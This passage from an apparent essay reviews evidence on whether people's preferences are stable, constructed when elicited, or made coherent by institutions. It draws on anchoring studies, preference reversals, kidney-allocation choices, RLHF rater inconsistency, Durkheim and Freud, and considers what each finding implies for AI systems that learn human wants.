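The gap between the middle values has shrunk from €3 to €1 because the rules put the price above most bids and below most asks. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes an experiment in which Knetsch, Tang and Thaler varied the pricing rule in ten-person auctions for coffee mugs. When the second-highest bid or second-lowest ask set the price, buyers raised their bids and sellers lowered their asks over time. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest ask set the price, buyers bid less and sellers asked for more. If people had simply been discovering what a mug was worth to them, it is hard to see why the direction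 of these changes should depend on the rule.

The rival mechanism is market discipline, in which people correct mistakes that cost them something. If a mug is worth €4 to Ruth and she bids €7, she loses €1 when the price is €5. When the price is €8, she doesn't get the mug and learns nothing from her mistake. She also learns nothing if she bids €7 for a mug worth €6 to her and buys it at €5. Discipline therefore works mainly on people whose valuations are close to the price, and a market can settle at a sensible price while many people in it still bid too much or too little.

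Discipline does seem to explain part of why the gap shrinks. The gap also shrinks in auctions where the middle bid or ask sets the price, and where people who move towards that price don't shift the middle. Loomes and colleagues controlled for shaping in a 2007 experiment and found that the gap still shrank with repetition.

They found, however, that repeating the market did not make preference reversal fade. In a typical case, a person chooses between an 80 per cent chance of €10 and a 20 per cent chance of €40. She picks the safer bet, but prices it at €7 and the riskier one at €9. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that some experience removed the usual reversal, but that people who carried on began to make the opposite one. Their results also count against shaping, because they saw little sign that bids followed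 past prices. Instead, people lowered their bids after bad outcomes.

Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, separated the two mechanisms more cleanly. They had 204 students sell lottery tickets in repeated eight-round auctions. They arranged some auctions so that certain students always sold at very good prices, or always faced prices too low to be worth taking. These students never made a costly mistake, so discipline couldn't explain any change in their asking prices. Their valuations still moved towards the market prices, although those prices carried no information about what the tickets were worth to them. Bringing discipline back sometimes weakened the effect of the earlier prices but did not remove it. Isoni and colleagues conclude that people have underlying preferences of some form, but that irrelevant prices can still shift them.

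Other writers disagree about the overall evidence. Ferreira and Gravel's *Revealing preference discovery* calls it mixed and lists the 2001 paper by Cubitt and colleagues among the studies in which choices become more rational with experience. Sugden, who worked on that research, recalls that violations of the standard theory often persisted. *Constructing Stable Preferences* develops a possibility that is awkward for both sides, that experienced consumers may have steady preferences because repeated choosing has consolidated them. Steady choices at the end of an experiment would then be weak evidence that the preference existed at the start.

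### How closely choices fit one ranking

Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested how consistent people's choices were in a large panel of Dutch households. Participants repeatedly divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that each had an equal chance of being the one that paid out. The price of putting money into each account changed between rounds. The researchers then measured how far each person's choices were from fitting a single ranking of the options, whatever that ranking might be.

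Their index is easiest to understand from a case with only two rounds. Suppose Ruth has €100 to spend on tokens in each.

| Round | Price of an A token | Price of a B token | She buys | She could have had the other round's tokens for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 | €2 | 20 A and 40 B | €80 |
| 2 | €2 | €1 | 40 A and 20 B | €80 |

In each round she could have bought the other bundle and kept €20, so she seems to prefer the first bundle in round 1 and the second in round 2. No single ranking allows both. The index is based on how much of her budget one would have to ignore to remove the contradiction. If she had only €80 to spend in each round, the other bundle would have taken all of it, and her choices would no longer show a strict preference in both directions. Her score is therefore 0.8, where 1 means no contradictions.

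Most of the Dutch participants made choices that came fairly close to fitting a single ranking, though scores varied widely and people with higher scores tended to belong to wealthier households. This supports the view, because the researchers did not assume any particular taste for risk and the participants had no long training in markets.

But a poor rule can earn a high score. If Ruth put everything into account A whatever it cost, she would score a perfect 1, because her choices would be consistent with caring only about A. Yet whenever A cost more than B, choosing B would have given her the same chance of a larger payment. *Ever since Allais* describes stricter tests that she would fail. One is whether a person's choices fit a ranking that never favours a plainly worse gamble, and another is whether they fit expected utility theory.

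### Stability over years

A person could choose consistently for half an hour and still rank the same options differently a year later. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger looked for such changes over two years by offering around 1,400 people choices between sooner and later real payments. The overall pattern of choices did not change, and individuals' answers correlated well from one year to the next by the standards of such research, although some people's choices were unstable.

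Ruth could easily be one of the people whose discount rate is stable and still not have a stable ranking of sleep and videos. If she discounts the future along the same hyperbola every year, she will reverse that ranking in the same way every work night.

The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) compared two accounts of why people's answers to attitude questions change between interviews. On one account, people have settled dispositions, and their answers vary around a fixed point. On the other, they update their views and keep the new ones. Three interviews can distinguish the accounts. Suppose Ruth rates her support for limits on phone apps at 5 out of 7, then at 3. If she has changed her mind, the 3 is the better guide to her next answer. If she has a settled disposition, the 3 was partly noise, and the 5 predicts her third answer as well as the 3 does.

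Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to many questions in the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over several years. Overall, the answers fitted settled dispositions better than lasting change. Lasting change did occur, somewhat more often among younger people and on questions about public behaviour or issues much in the news. A bill about phones might well become such an issue.

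Their result suggests that an AI should not treat each new answer as a new want. But the survey question is worded the same way each time, so the result can't show whether Ruth would give the same answer if the wording changed. A person's settled attitudes can also conflict, as when she spends her whole adult life wanting both lower taxes and better hospitals.

### Conflict as a stable pattern

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work suggests that such conflicts may be a lasting part of how people's values fit together. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) summarises his theory, in which acting on any one of ten broad values serves some of the others and works against the rest. Schwartz asked people in many countries how important various values were to them and arranged the ten in a circle. Values that go together, such as power and achievement, are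 neighbours, while those that tend to conflict, such as achieving success for oneself and caring for others, lie opposite each other. People in different countries prioritise different values, but Schwartz found a similar circle in most places.

If he is right, Ruth's assistant could expect her to feel some tensions for years, and need not treat each one as an error that more data will remove. But the pattern comes from comparing people. For example, those who care more than others about success tend to care less than others about equality, which does not show how often a single person feels torn between the two.

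A stable tension between values also need not always produce a conflict. Like the desires Williams discussed, values often conflict only because of circumstances. In an example from Chhogyal and colleagues, someone who values both frugality and quality can satisfy both if a shop halves the price of its sturdier table. But they argue that a few pairs of values always conflict, such as favouring a free market and favouring a regulated one.

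### Large and unfamiliar questions

Most of the evidence for underlying preferences comes from choices about mugs, cards and small gambles, but people may most want an AI's help with choices they make once or twice in a lifetime. Ruth can't take the job in another city eight times and correct her mistakes after each round. If she moves and regrets it, she won't know how she would have felt if she had stayed.

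Some lessons carry over from one kind of choice to another. Loomes and colleagues review experiments in which researchers used money pumps to take real money from people who showed preference reversal. The participants soon became consistent, and they stayed more consistent on new gambles, even imaginary ones whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. But they became consistent mainly by putting a lower price on the long shot, and some then valued other long shots less too. They may have learned to distrust unlikely prizes without learning how much they wanted the prizes themselves. Loomes and colleagues add that inconsistency seldom has such quick penalties in ordinary life, except in confidence tricks.

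The view holds up less well for moral questions. In emails that Sugden published after Kahneman's death, Kahneman describes two informal observations. He and his colleagues asked people whether they would buy another theatre ticket after losing the first, and whether they would still buy a ticket after losing the same amount in cash. People who were asked about the lost ticket first often said no, then said yes when asked about the lost cash. People who were asked about the cash first said yes to both. Kahneman took this to mean that people regard one of the two answers as closer to their "true self". He saw a different reaction when people chose between public health programmes described by either the lives saved or the lives lost. Those who noticed that they had answered the two versions differently were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed to them more truly their own.

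These were casual observations, and Sugden doubts that people have a true self to consult even about tickets. Still, even Kahneman, who was defending the idea of true preferences, gave up on finding a complete set of them. If he is right, an assistant that asked Ruth enough questions could learn which of her answers about everyday spending she stands by, and still find no settled answer about how to weigh lives. It would also need a way to tell the two cases apart, because she could reply just as promptly in both.

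## The view that wants are constructed when people are asked

The people Kahneman left dumbfounded may have had no preference between the health programmes until he asked for one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic thought that people often form preferences only when asked, even about matters much more ordinary than public health. Such a preference can still be sincere, and Ruth may act on it at once.

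### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. For example, suppose someone offers Ruth these two bets.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout | Ruth's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 90% | €10 | €9 | €9.05 |
| Riskier | 15% | €60 | €9 | €11.55 |

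When she is asked to choose, she looks at how likely she is to win and takes the safer bet. When she is asked for a price, she has to answer in euros, so she starts from the prize and takes something off for the chance of losing. Taking the full 10 per cent off €10 and the full 85 per cent off €60 would give €9 for both bets. But if she takes off only 95 per cent of those amounts, she prices the safer bet at €9.05 and the riskier one at €11.55. The same 5 per cent shortfall adds far more to the price of the riskier bet because its prize is larger and its chance of losing is higher.

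If she acts on both answers, a trader can run a money pump on her. He sells her the riskier bet for €11.55, swaps it for the safer one and buys that back for €9.05, which leaves her €2.50 poorer.

Someone who believes in underlying preferences could dismiss Ruth's prices as mistakes more easily than a reversal described in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). In that study, people judged two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately thought better of the first. People who saw them side by side preferred the second, presumably because 5,000 jobs is hard to judge without another number for comparison. Neither group made an obvious error. AI developers who ask people to score answers one at a time may therefore get a different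 ranking from developers who ask for comparisons.

The political scientist John Zaller explained unstable political opinions in a similar way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) summarises his idea that a person holds many considerations about an issue and answers from the few that are salient when someone asks. Suppose Ruth has ten considerations about the bill on video apps, six for it and four against. If three come to mind at random and she goes with the majority, she supports the bill two times in three. If she is asked on two separate occasions, her answers conflict about 44 per cent of the time, even though her considerations haven't changed. A pollster who mentions tired schoolchildren first can make her more likely to say yes without telling her anything new.

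### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

Ariely and colleagues tested whether people have a settled money value even for ordinary goods. At the first meeting of a market research course at MIT's business school, they showed 55 students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning prices. Each student first said whether she would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, then stated the most she would pay. A random device decided which of the two answers would count. If her stated maximum counted, she bought the product at a randomly drawn price, provided that price was no higher than her maximum, so she had nothing to gain by misstating it. No student could buy more than one product.

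The digits have nothing to do with taste, but students with high numbers offered far more.

| Product | Average bid, lowest fifth of numbers | Average bid, highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
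| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

Students with the highest numbers offered more than twice as much for the average wine as students with the lowest numbers offered for the rare one. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* concludes that the same person can value an item at $10 or $30 depending on historical accidents. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

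They explain it by supposing that a person has a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. Say a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and her number ends in 25. Because $25 falls inside both ranges, they don't determine whether she will accept that price for either bottle. She says yes to the average bottle, for whatever reason, and this sets a precedent for her later bids. If the average wine is worth at least $25, the rare one must be worth more, so she bids accordingly. If her number had ended in 12 and she had refused the average bottle at that price, her bids would have been lower but just as orderly.

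Orderly choices are therefore poor evidence that a person started with a stable set of values. Someone who started without one, but remembered all her earlier choices and wanted to be consistent with them, would never violate transitivity, and nobody could run a money pump on her. Demand curves are poor evidence too, because even people who choose at random within their budgets will on average buy less of a thing when its price goes up, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962. With €100 to spend, a random shopper buys an average of 50 units at €1 each but only 25 at €2, because at the higher price she can afford at most 50.

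To rule out the possibility that the students just didn't know enough about keyboards and wine, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people at MIT an unpleasant 30-second tone. They asked some participants whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others the same question about 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. All then named the payment they would require to hear the tone for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40, and the rest asked for about 44. The groups differed even though everyone had just heard the tone, and the effect persisted as they heard it more.

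### Replications

Later researchers disagree about how easily an irrelevant number can shift people's valuations. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who generated their numbers on a computer. The original study found correlations of 0.32 to 0.52 between the number and the stated value. In the repeat, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 for 79 students who named selling prices, and were all close to zero for 78 others who named buying prices. They also found no effect on prices for simple lotteries.

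Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, came to the opposite conclusion. They suspected that differences in procedure explained the conflicting results, so they varied the procedure across three experiments. Some students used social security numbers and others used random ones. Some took part in class and others in a laboratory, and in one experiment some first had to think about what they had paid for similar things. The number still affected what students would pay, and none of the variations explained why earlier studies had disagreed. When they pooled the earlier studies with their own, they found an effect overall and no sign that selective publication had produced it. They also report that Maniadis, Tufano and List failed to replicate a version of the experiment with unpleasant sounds.

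In Amsterdam, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, made it as clear as they could to participants that the number was arbitrary. Each of 316 students rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named their lowest selling price. Students with the highest fifth of rolls asked for €6.74 on average and those with the lowest fifth asked for €6.29, a difference that could be due to chance. The wine cost €6 or €7.50 in the shops, so the rolls fell well within the range of plausible prices.

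Ioannidis and colleagues then compared earlier experiments that used real payments. Anchors affected valuations when people could have taken them as informative and had no effect when they were transparently random, although only a few studies used transparently random anchors. In one earlier experiment, about a third of participants said they had thought even their social security numbers were informative. Ioannidis and colleagues also doubt that the numbers in Yoon's experiments were plainly random, because the instructions allowed students to think the numbers were related to the true price. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, many of them unrelated to buying and selling, finds a large overall effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number, and there is evidence that paying people for good answers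 also reduces it.

So the threefold differences in the original study exaggerate how easily a stray number can move people. A shopper who takes a number as a hint about what wine is worth is changing her belief about the wine, which is compatible with her having underlying preferences. This weakens the case that Ruth has no value for a bottle of wine until someone asks her. An assistant still faces a practical difficulty, since few people would treat a figure it suggested as random.

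### Sixty choices between kidney patients

Prices may be a special case, because people seldom have to name one. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied moral choices instead, asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain, their time spent waiting, their past drinking and whether they had committed violent crimes.

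Participants were asked to complete five sessions of 60 kidney choices each, with up to three days between sessions. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. People who return for a third session are probably more conscientious than average, so others might be less consistent.

Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a new order each time. In the two easiest, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four facts favoured each patient. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often on the harder choices. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so 34 to 38 per cent of the time over six to ten repetitions, because whichever patient won more of the tosses would count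 as the usual answer. On the hard choices, participants departed from their usual answer more than half as often as a coin-tosser would.

People also changed their answers more often if they took many facts into account, and somewhat more often if they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues infer that the changes were more than random noise. But the link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because the standard choice formula predicts the same link for a person whose values never change. With β at 1, she picks the patient she values less about 6 per cent of the time if the two patients differ by 2.75 units of utility, and about 20 per cent of the time if they differ by 1.39.

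The better evidence of change comes from comparing whole sessions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's choices in each session, then measured how much the same person's models agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected for chance, so two models that agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, when chance alone would give 50 per cent, scored 0.6. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which would not happen if people had fixed values and a steady rate of error, but the correlation was only −0.12.

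The participants changed in different ways. One group of 147 answered the repeated choices consistently and had stable models. Another 49 also answered consistently, but their models shifted. As the sessions went on, both groups tended to rely on fewer facts and give more weight to the one they cared about most. A third group of 55 kept weighing many facts in much the same way but often changed their answers to the repeated choices. The remaining 153 answered inconsistently, and the weight they gave to each fact shifted a good deal from session to session.

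These differences affected how well an AI could predict people's choices. Keswani and colleagues trained individual neural networks on each participant's choices and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on choices pooled from everyone. The individual networks' error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For GPT-2, which predicted every group worse than the individual networks did, the gap was 5 points. For the least stable group, networks trained on a single session tended to get worse as the participant made more choices, and this was clear for three of the four sessions used for training.

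An AI trained on these people's choices would have to favour some of their answers over others. If someone relied on fewer facts by the fourth session because she had worked out what matters to her, her later choices deserve more weight, but if she was just tired, her earlier ones do. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Their study covered at most two weeks and the participants were lay people making hypothetical decisions, so the rates may not apply to doctors, or to changes of mind that take years.

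### Judgements with no preference behind them

Keswani and colleagues mostly assume that participants have moral preferences, whether settled or still forming. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of the judgements developers use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) express no preference. The political scientist Philip Converse reached a similar conclusion about opinion surveys in 1964. He found that people's answers to some political questions were barely related to their answers to the same questions at another time, and he called such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and answers can change greatly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

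Ghafouri and colleagues sort recorded judgements into four types. Besides non-attitudes and constructed preferences, there are measurement artefacts, which come from faults in the task or careless reading, and genuine preferences. To tell them apart, they propose checking whether a person gives similar answers when she

- sees the same item at another time,
- sees the same content in different words,
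- sees the options in a different order, or
- judges other items that involve the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to existing collections of human ratings on scales up to 100. In PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with AI models, they found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same reply to the same message at least 15 points apart. One person had rated the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They judged only one of the 44 cases to reflect a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

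These proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that more than half of all the ratings are empty. The sorting is also partly circular, because Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gives anyone a reason to prefer one thing to another. A greeting was therefore always likely to count as a non-attitude. A person who can't say whether "Hi there!" deserves 50 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to an insult, much as the business students could rank wines without knowing what they were worth.

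The results for PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI would be, are harder to dismiss. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of requests they considered equivalent, and 16.7 per cent of the pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Less consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistencies would not simply cancel out in a large sample. For 18.6 per cent of requests, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether leaving those raters out would produce a better AI.

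A consistent rater can still mislead developers if she understands the question differently from everyone else. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people wrote when asked how an AI should behave. The most common request was truthfulness, made by 49 per cent, but some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Each of these people might score answers for truthfulness consistently, and pass all four checks, while judging different things.

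### Firm wants and close calls

A defender of stable wants can accept most of this evidence and reply that it concerns close decisions. Researchers who study preference reversals use bets of nearly equal value. If the riskier bet's prize were €20 instead of €60, Ruth's method would price that bet at €3.85, and she would both choose the safer bet and price it higher. Ariely and colleagues' own explanation allows for this, because a price outside a person's range makes the decision easy whatever her social security number. The kidney choices also fit, because people changed their answers least when nearly all the facts pointed the same way. Ruth may likewise have no exact figure for what an hour's sleep is worth and still be certain that she doesn't want to fall asleep at the wheel.

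This seems right but incomplete. It means an assistant can rely on many of Ruth's wants without asking her, but a choice can be both close and important. When the facts split four against four, one patient still goes without a kidney. Ruth's choice between the job in another city and living near her mother is among the most important she will make, and she can't rank the two. The person who gave the reactor requests 100 and 0 wasn't choosing between near equals either. Human judgement is most useful to developers on contested questions, where people probably have the fewest firm wants.

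If Ruth changes her answer about the bill, the change could be noise, a real change of mind, or a sign that she has no preference. It would help to know which, and asking her repeatedly should show the difference.

| | Noise around a settled want | Real change | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked again the same day | Usually the same answer | Usually the same answer | Close to chance, unless she remembers her first answer |
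| Asked again weeks later | No more changes than on the same day | More changes, and the new answer lasts | Close to chance |
| Asked in different words | No more changes than with the same words | The new answer survives | The answer follows the wording |
| Allowed to say "no opinion" | Seldom says so | Seldom says so | Often says so |

The kidney study's design allows the first comparison, because each repeated choice appeared twice within a session and again in later ones. If a person contradicted herself 15 per cent of the time both within and between sessions, noise alone could explain it. If she did so 5 per cent of the time within sessions and 20 per cent between them, she probably changed her mind. Someone who is indifferent will also answer close to chance, but a small bonus would settle her choice.

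Constructed preferences are harder to detect, because Ruth may remember her first answer and stick to it. A researcher would have to randomly vary what people see before they first answer, then ask them again much later. If people who saw different things later give similar answers, they probably had an underlying preference before they were asked. If their answers still differ, the first question helped create the preference, and an assistant that asks Ruth what she wants may be partly responsible for what she continues to want.

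## The view that social institutions make wants coherent

If a single question can give Ruth a lasting preference, the arrangements she lives under every day may shape her wants far more. Her train leaves at 7:10, her manager expects her at nine, and her colleagues would notice if she fell asleep at her desk. Some writers hold that much of the coherence in people's wants comes from arrangements like these.

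Several thinkers each contributed part of this argument. The sociologist Émile Durkheim held that a person's desires have no natural limit and that society has to set one. Sigmund Freud described how people come to enforce such limits on themselves. Later, some philosophers argued that people look rational mostly where their circumstances leave them little choice. Together, these claims imply that anyone who infers Ruth's wants from her behaviour is learning partly about the rules she lives under.

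### Desires without a limit

Durkheim made his case in his 1897 book *Suicide*. During a financial crisis in Vienna, the number of suicides rose from 153 in 1873 to 216 in 1874. He rejected poverty as the explanation because suicide also became more common in good times. In Italy, where industry and wages grew quickly after unification, the rate rose from 29 per million people in 1864–70 to 40.6 in 1877. Calabria, which was very poor, had almost no suicides. He concluded that abrupt change, whether for better or worse, led to more suicides.

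Durkheim explained this by comparing people with animals. An animal stops eating once it has replaced what its body used up. People can always imagine living better, and nothing in their bodies or minds limits how much comfort they want. Without outside control, he wrote, our capacity for feeling is "an insatiable and bottomless abyss". Someone with an unlimited goal never gets any closer to it, so she can't enjoy her progress.

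The limit therefore has to come from outside her, but force alone can't impose it, because people restrain their desires only at a point they accept as just. Durkheim thought that only society had the necessary authority. Public opinion sets a rough standard of living for each occupation, with a ceiling on what a worker may reasonably hope for and a floor below which others won't willingly let him fall. Within that range he can try to better himself, and fail without despair. He must also believe that people get their positions fairly. A crash drops people into positions whose limits they haven't learned to accept, and a boom makes the old limits obsolete before anyone has agreed on new ones. Durkheim called this loss of regulation anomie, and thought it had become permanent in trade and industry as religion, government and occupational associations lost control over them. In France he counted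 440 suicides per million people in trade and 240 in agriculture.

These figures compare whole countries and occupations, so they can't show that the people who died had unlimited desires. Durkheim's argument also concerns only one kind of coherence, the fit between a person's wants and her means. A merchant who always prefers more money to less has unlimited desire, but his preferences are still transitive. A limit could still help people whose wants compete for the same hours. If the merchant knew how much money was enough, he could stop working once he had it and spend the time on other things he wants.

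Parts of the book suggest that society also creates the problem. Durkheim complained that his contemporaries praised the longing for infinity as "a mark of moral distinction" and treated swift progress as an article of faith. If people learn from others to want without end, then institutions cause some of the insatiability he attributed to individuals. Ruth's app always has another video ready, and it may have given her a habit she would not have developed with a television channel that stopped broadcasting at midnight.

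### Conscience and its cost

In *Civilization and Its Discontents*, Freud (1930) explained how an outside limit becomes part of a person. A small child gives up forbidden pleasures for fear of losing his parents' love, and has nothing to fear if they never find out. Freud thought that many adults remain at this stage, with the community in place of the parents. Others internalized their parents' authority as children, and it became what Freud called the super-ego, the part of the mind that acts as conscience. He compared it to "a garrison in a conquered city". The super-ego directs at the child the aggression he wanted to direct at his parents, so even a leniently raised child can develop a harsh conscience.

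Freud argued that nobody can hide a wish from his own conscience. Someone who gives up a pleasure for fear of his parents has no reason to feel guilty afterwards, but someone who gives it up for fear of his conscience still feels guilty because he still wants it. Each renunciation also makes the conscience stricter, and Freud thought people could not have civilisation without this growing guilt.

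In Thaler's account, guilt acts like a tax on each cashew, so a guest who eats none feels no guilt. In Freud's account, she also feels guilty for wanting them. Suppose Ruth feels 10 units of guilt for wanting the videos and another 30 if she watches them. Only the 30 can affect her choice, because she feels the 10 whether or not she watches.

The philosopher Edward Harcourt writes in *Freud vs Aristotle* that Aristotle thought upbringing could transform a person's nature so thoroughly that virtue and happiness would go together. Freud, on Harcourt's reading, thought that conflicting impulses survive and can cause trouble for the rest of a person's life. If Aristotle was right, a good upbringing could make Ruth's wants coherent. On Freud's account, it would make her conduct more orderly but leave her wants in conflict and add guilt to them.

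Hofmann and colleagues' survey of daily desires fits Aristotle somewhat better, since people with high self-control reported weaker desires and less conflict. Freud could answer that guilt is often unconscious, but this claim makes his theory hard to test. He also came to suspect that only thwarted aggression turns into guilt. If so, giving up the videos would make Ruth feel guilty only indirectly, by making her angry with whoever stopped her.

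### Explaining choices by circumstances

Economists and political scientists often use rational choice theory, which describes people as choosing whatever best satisfies their preferences given their beliefs. Most philosophers read it as a theory of what goes on in people's minds. Debra Satz and John Ferejohn proposed another reading in a 1994 article. According to John Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), they thought the theory succeeds when it describes the pressures of a situation. Managers may care about prestige, their staff or an easy life, but competition makes firms behave as if they were maximising profit. Peasants close to starvation avoid risk, whoever they are. Satz and Ferejohn therefore found the theory "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

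Suppose a farmer needs 100 sacks of grain to feed his family for a year. One crop always yields 110 sacks. Another is equally likely to yield 200 or 60, which averages 130. He plants the safe crop, as almost anyone in his place would. If he already had 50 sacks in his barn, he might well plant the second crop, because even the bad harvest would leave him with 110. What he wants would be the same in both cases, but an observer who saw only the first choice might conclude that he dislikes risk.

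Satz and Ferejohn don't deny that people have beliefs and desires, and they accept that a psychological reading suits some cases. In Protevi's summary, the danger is building a theory of human psychology from behaviour under severe constraint. In a reply to critics of rational choice theory, Ferejohn and Satz allow that a single causal account of action may hold only in some domains of choice. Ruth's behaviour at 8:55 on a work morning is easy to predict from her circumstances, but at midnight, alone with her phone, she is far less constrained, and her conflicting wants can show more in what she does.

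In *Economic Reason*, the philosopher Andy Clark argues that institutions play a part in human reasoning. He describes reasoning as a series of quick responses, made under heavy time pressure and closely fitted to structures outside the person. In his view, economists' models of perfectly rational people work as well as they do because people make many economic decisions in settings that reduce how much reasoning they have to do themselves.

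Vallier (2015), in *Is Economic Rationality in the Head?*, accepts that institutions help people choose well but insists that the rationality belongs to the people. In his theory, thinking and deciding take effort, and behaviour that looks irrational may be a sensible way to avoid it. Suppose Ruth could save 60 cents by comparing thirty jars of jam, but she would pay €1 to avoid the effort. So she buys her usual jar. If the shop starts printing the price per kilo on every shelf, comparing becomes so easy that she would pay only 10 cents to avoid it. She then compares the jars and buys a cheaper one. Her choice now looks more rational, though all along she wanted to save money without too much trouble.

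### Orderly markets with random traders

An extreme way to test how much order comes from institutions is to remove the preferences and see what remains. Becker's random shoppers, who produce an ordinary demand curve by chance, do this for a budget. If a shopper has income I, and every share of it is equally likely to go on a good with price p, she buys an average of

I/(2p)

units, so doubling the price halves the average. Demand falls even if someone compensates her for the higher price. Suppose she has €100 to divide between this good and another, and each costs €1, so that at first she buys an average of 50 units of each. When the first good goes up to €2, she receives an extra €50, just enough to keep buying 50 of each. She now buys an average of 37.5 units of the first good and 75 of the second. An economist would normally say that she had replaced the dearer good with the cheaper one,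 but she isn't trying to replace anything.

The random shopper's purchases are orderly only on average. If she chooses at random again after a good's price doubles, she will buy more of that good one time in four. Over many rounds, her purchases would contradict each other far more than those of most of the Dutch participants Choi and colleagues tested, so a budget alone can't explain their consistency. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments in which researchers used the random shopper as a rival to rational choice theory.

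Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts an objection from the economist Israel Kirzner, who argued that Becker hadn't really got rid of rationality. Becker's shoppers take prices as given, but somebody still has to set those prices and have a reason to change them.

Gode and Sunder (1993) simulated double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when a bid meets an offer. The traders were simple programs that set the prices themselves by making random bids and offers. Gode and Sunder ran the auctions with and without a budget rule that stopped buyers from paying more than a good was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than it cost them. They measured efficiency, the total gain from trade as a share of the largest gain possible. The budget rule was enough to bring efficiency close to 100 per cent.

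A market with four people shows why such a rule helps. Anna values a good at €10 and Ben values it at €4. Carla can supply one for €2 and Dev can supply one for €8. The total gain is largest, at €8, if Anna buys from Carla and the others don't trade. Without a budget rule, random bids sooner or later lead all four to trade. The two goods are then worth €14 to the buyers and cost the sellers €10, so the total gain is €4 and efficiency is 50 per cent.

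Under the rule, Ben can never buy from Dev. Suppose that in each round a random buyer meets a random seller. The buyer bids any amount from zero to what the good is worth to them, the seller asks any amount from their cost to €12, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

| Who meets | Chance of a deal | Gain from that deal |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Carla | 32% | €8 |
| Anna and Dev | 5% | €2 |
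| Ben and Carla | 5% | €2 |
| Ben and Dev | 0% | none |

Anna and Carla make the first deal about 76 per cent of the time, which leaves Ben and Dev unable to trade. When a different pair trades first, the remaining two eventually trade as well, and the two trades together gain €4. Average efficiency is therefore about 88 per cent, though none of the four tries to get a good deal or learns anything.

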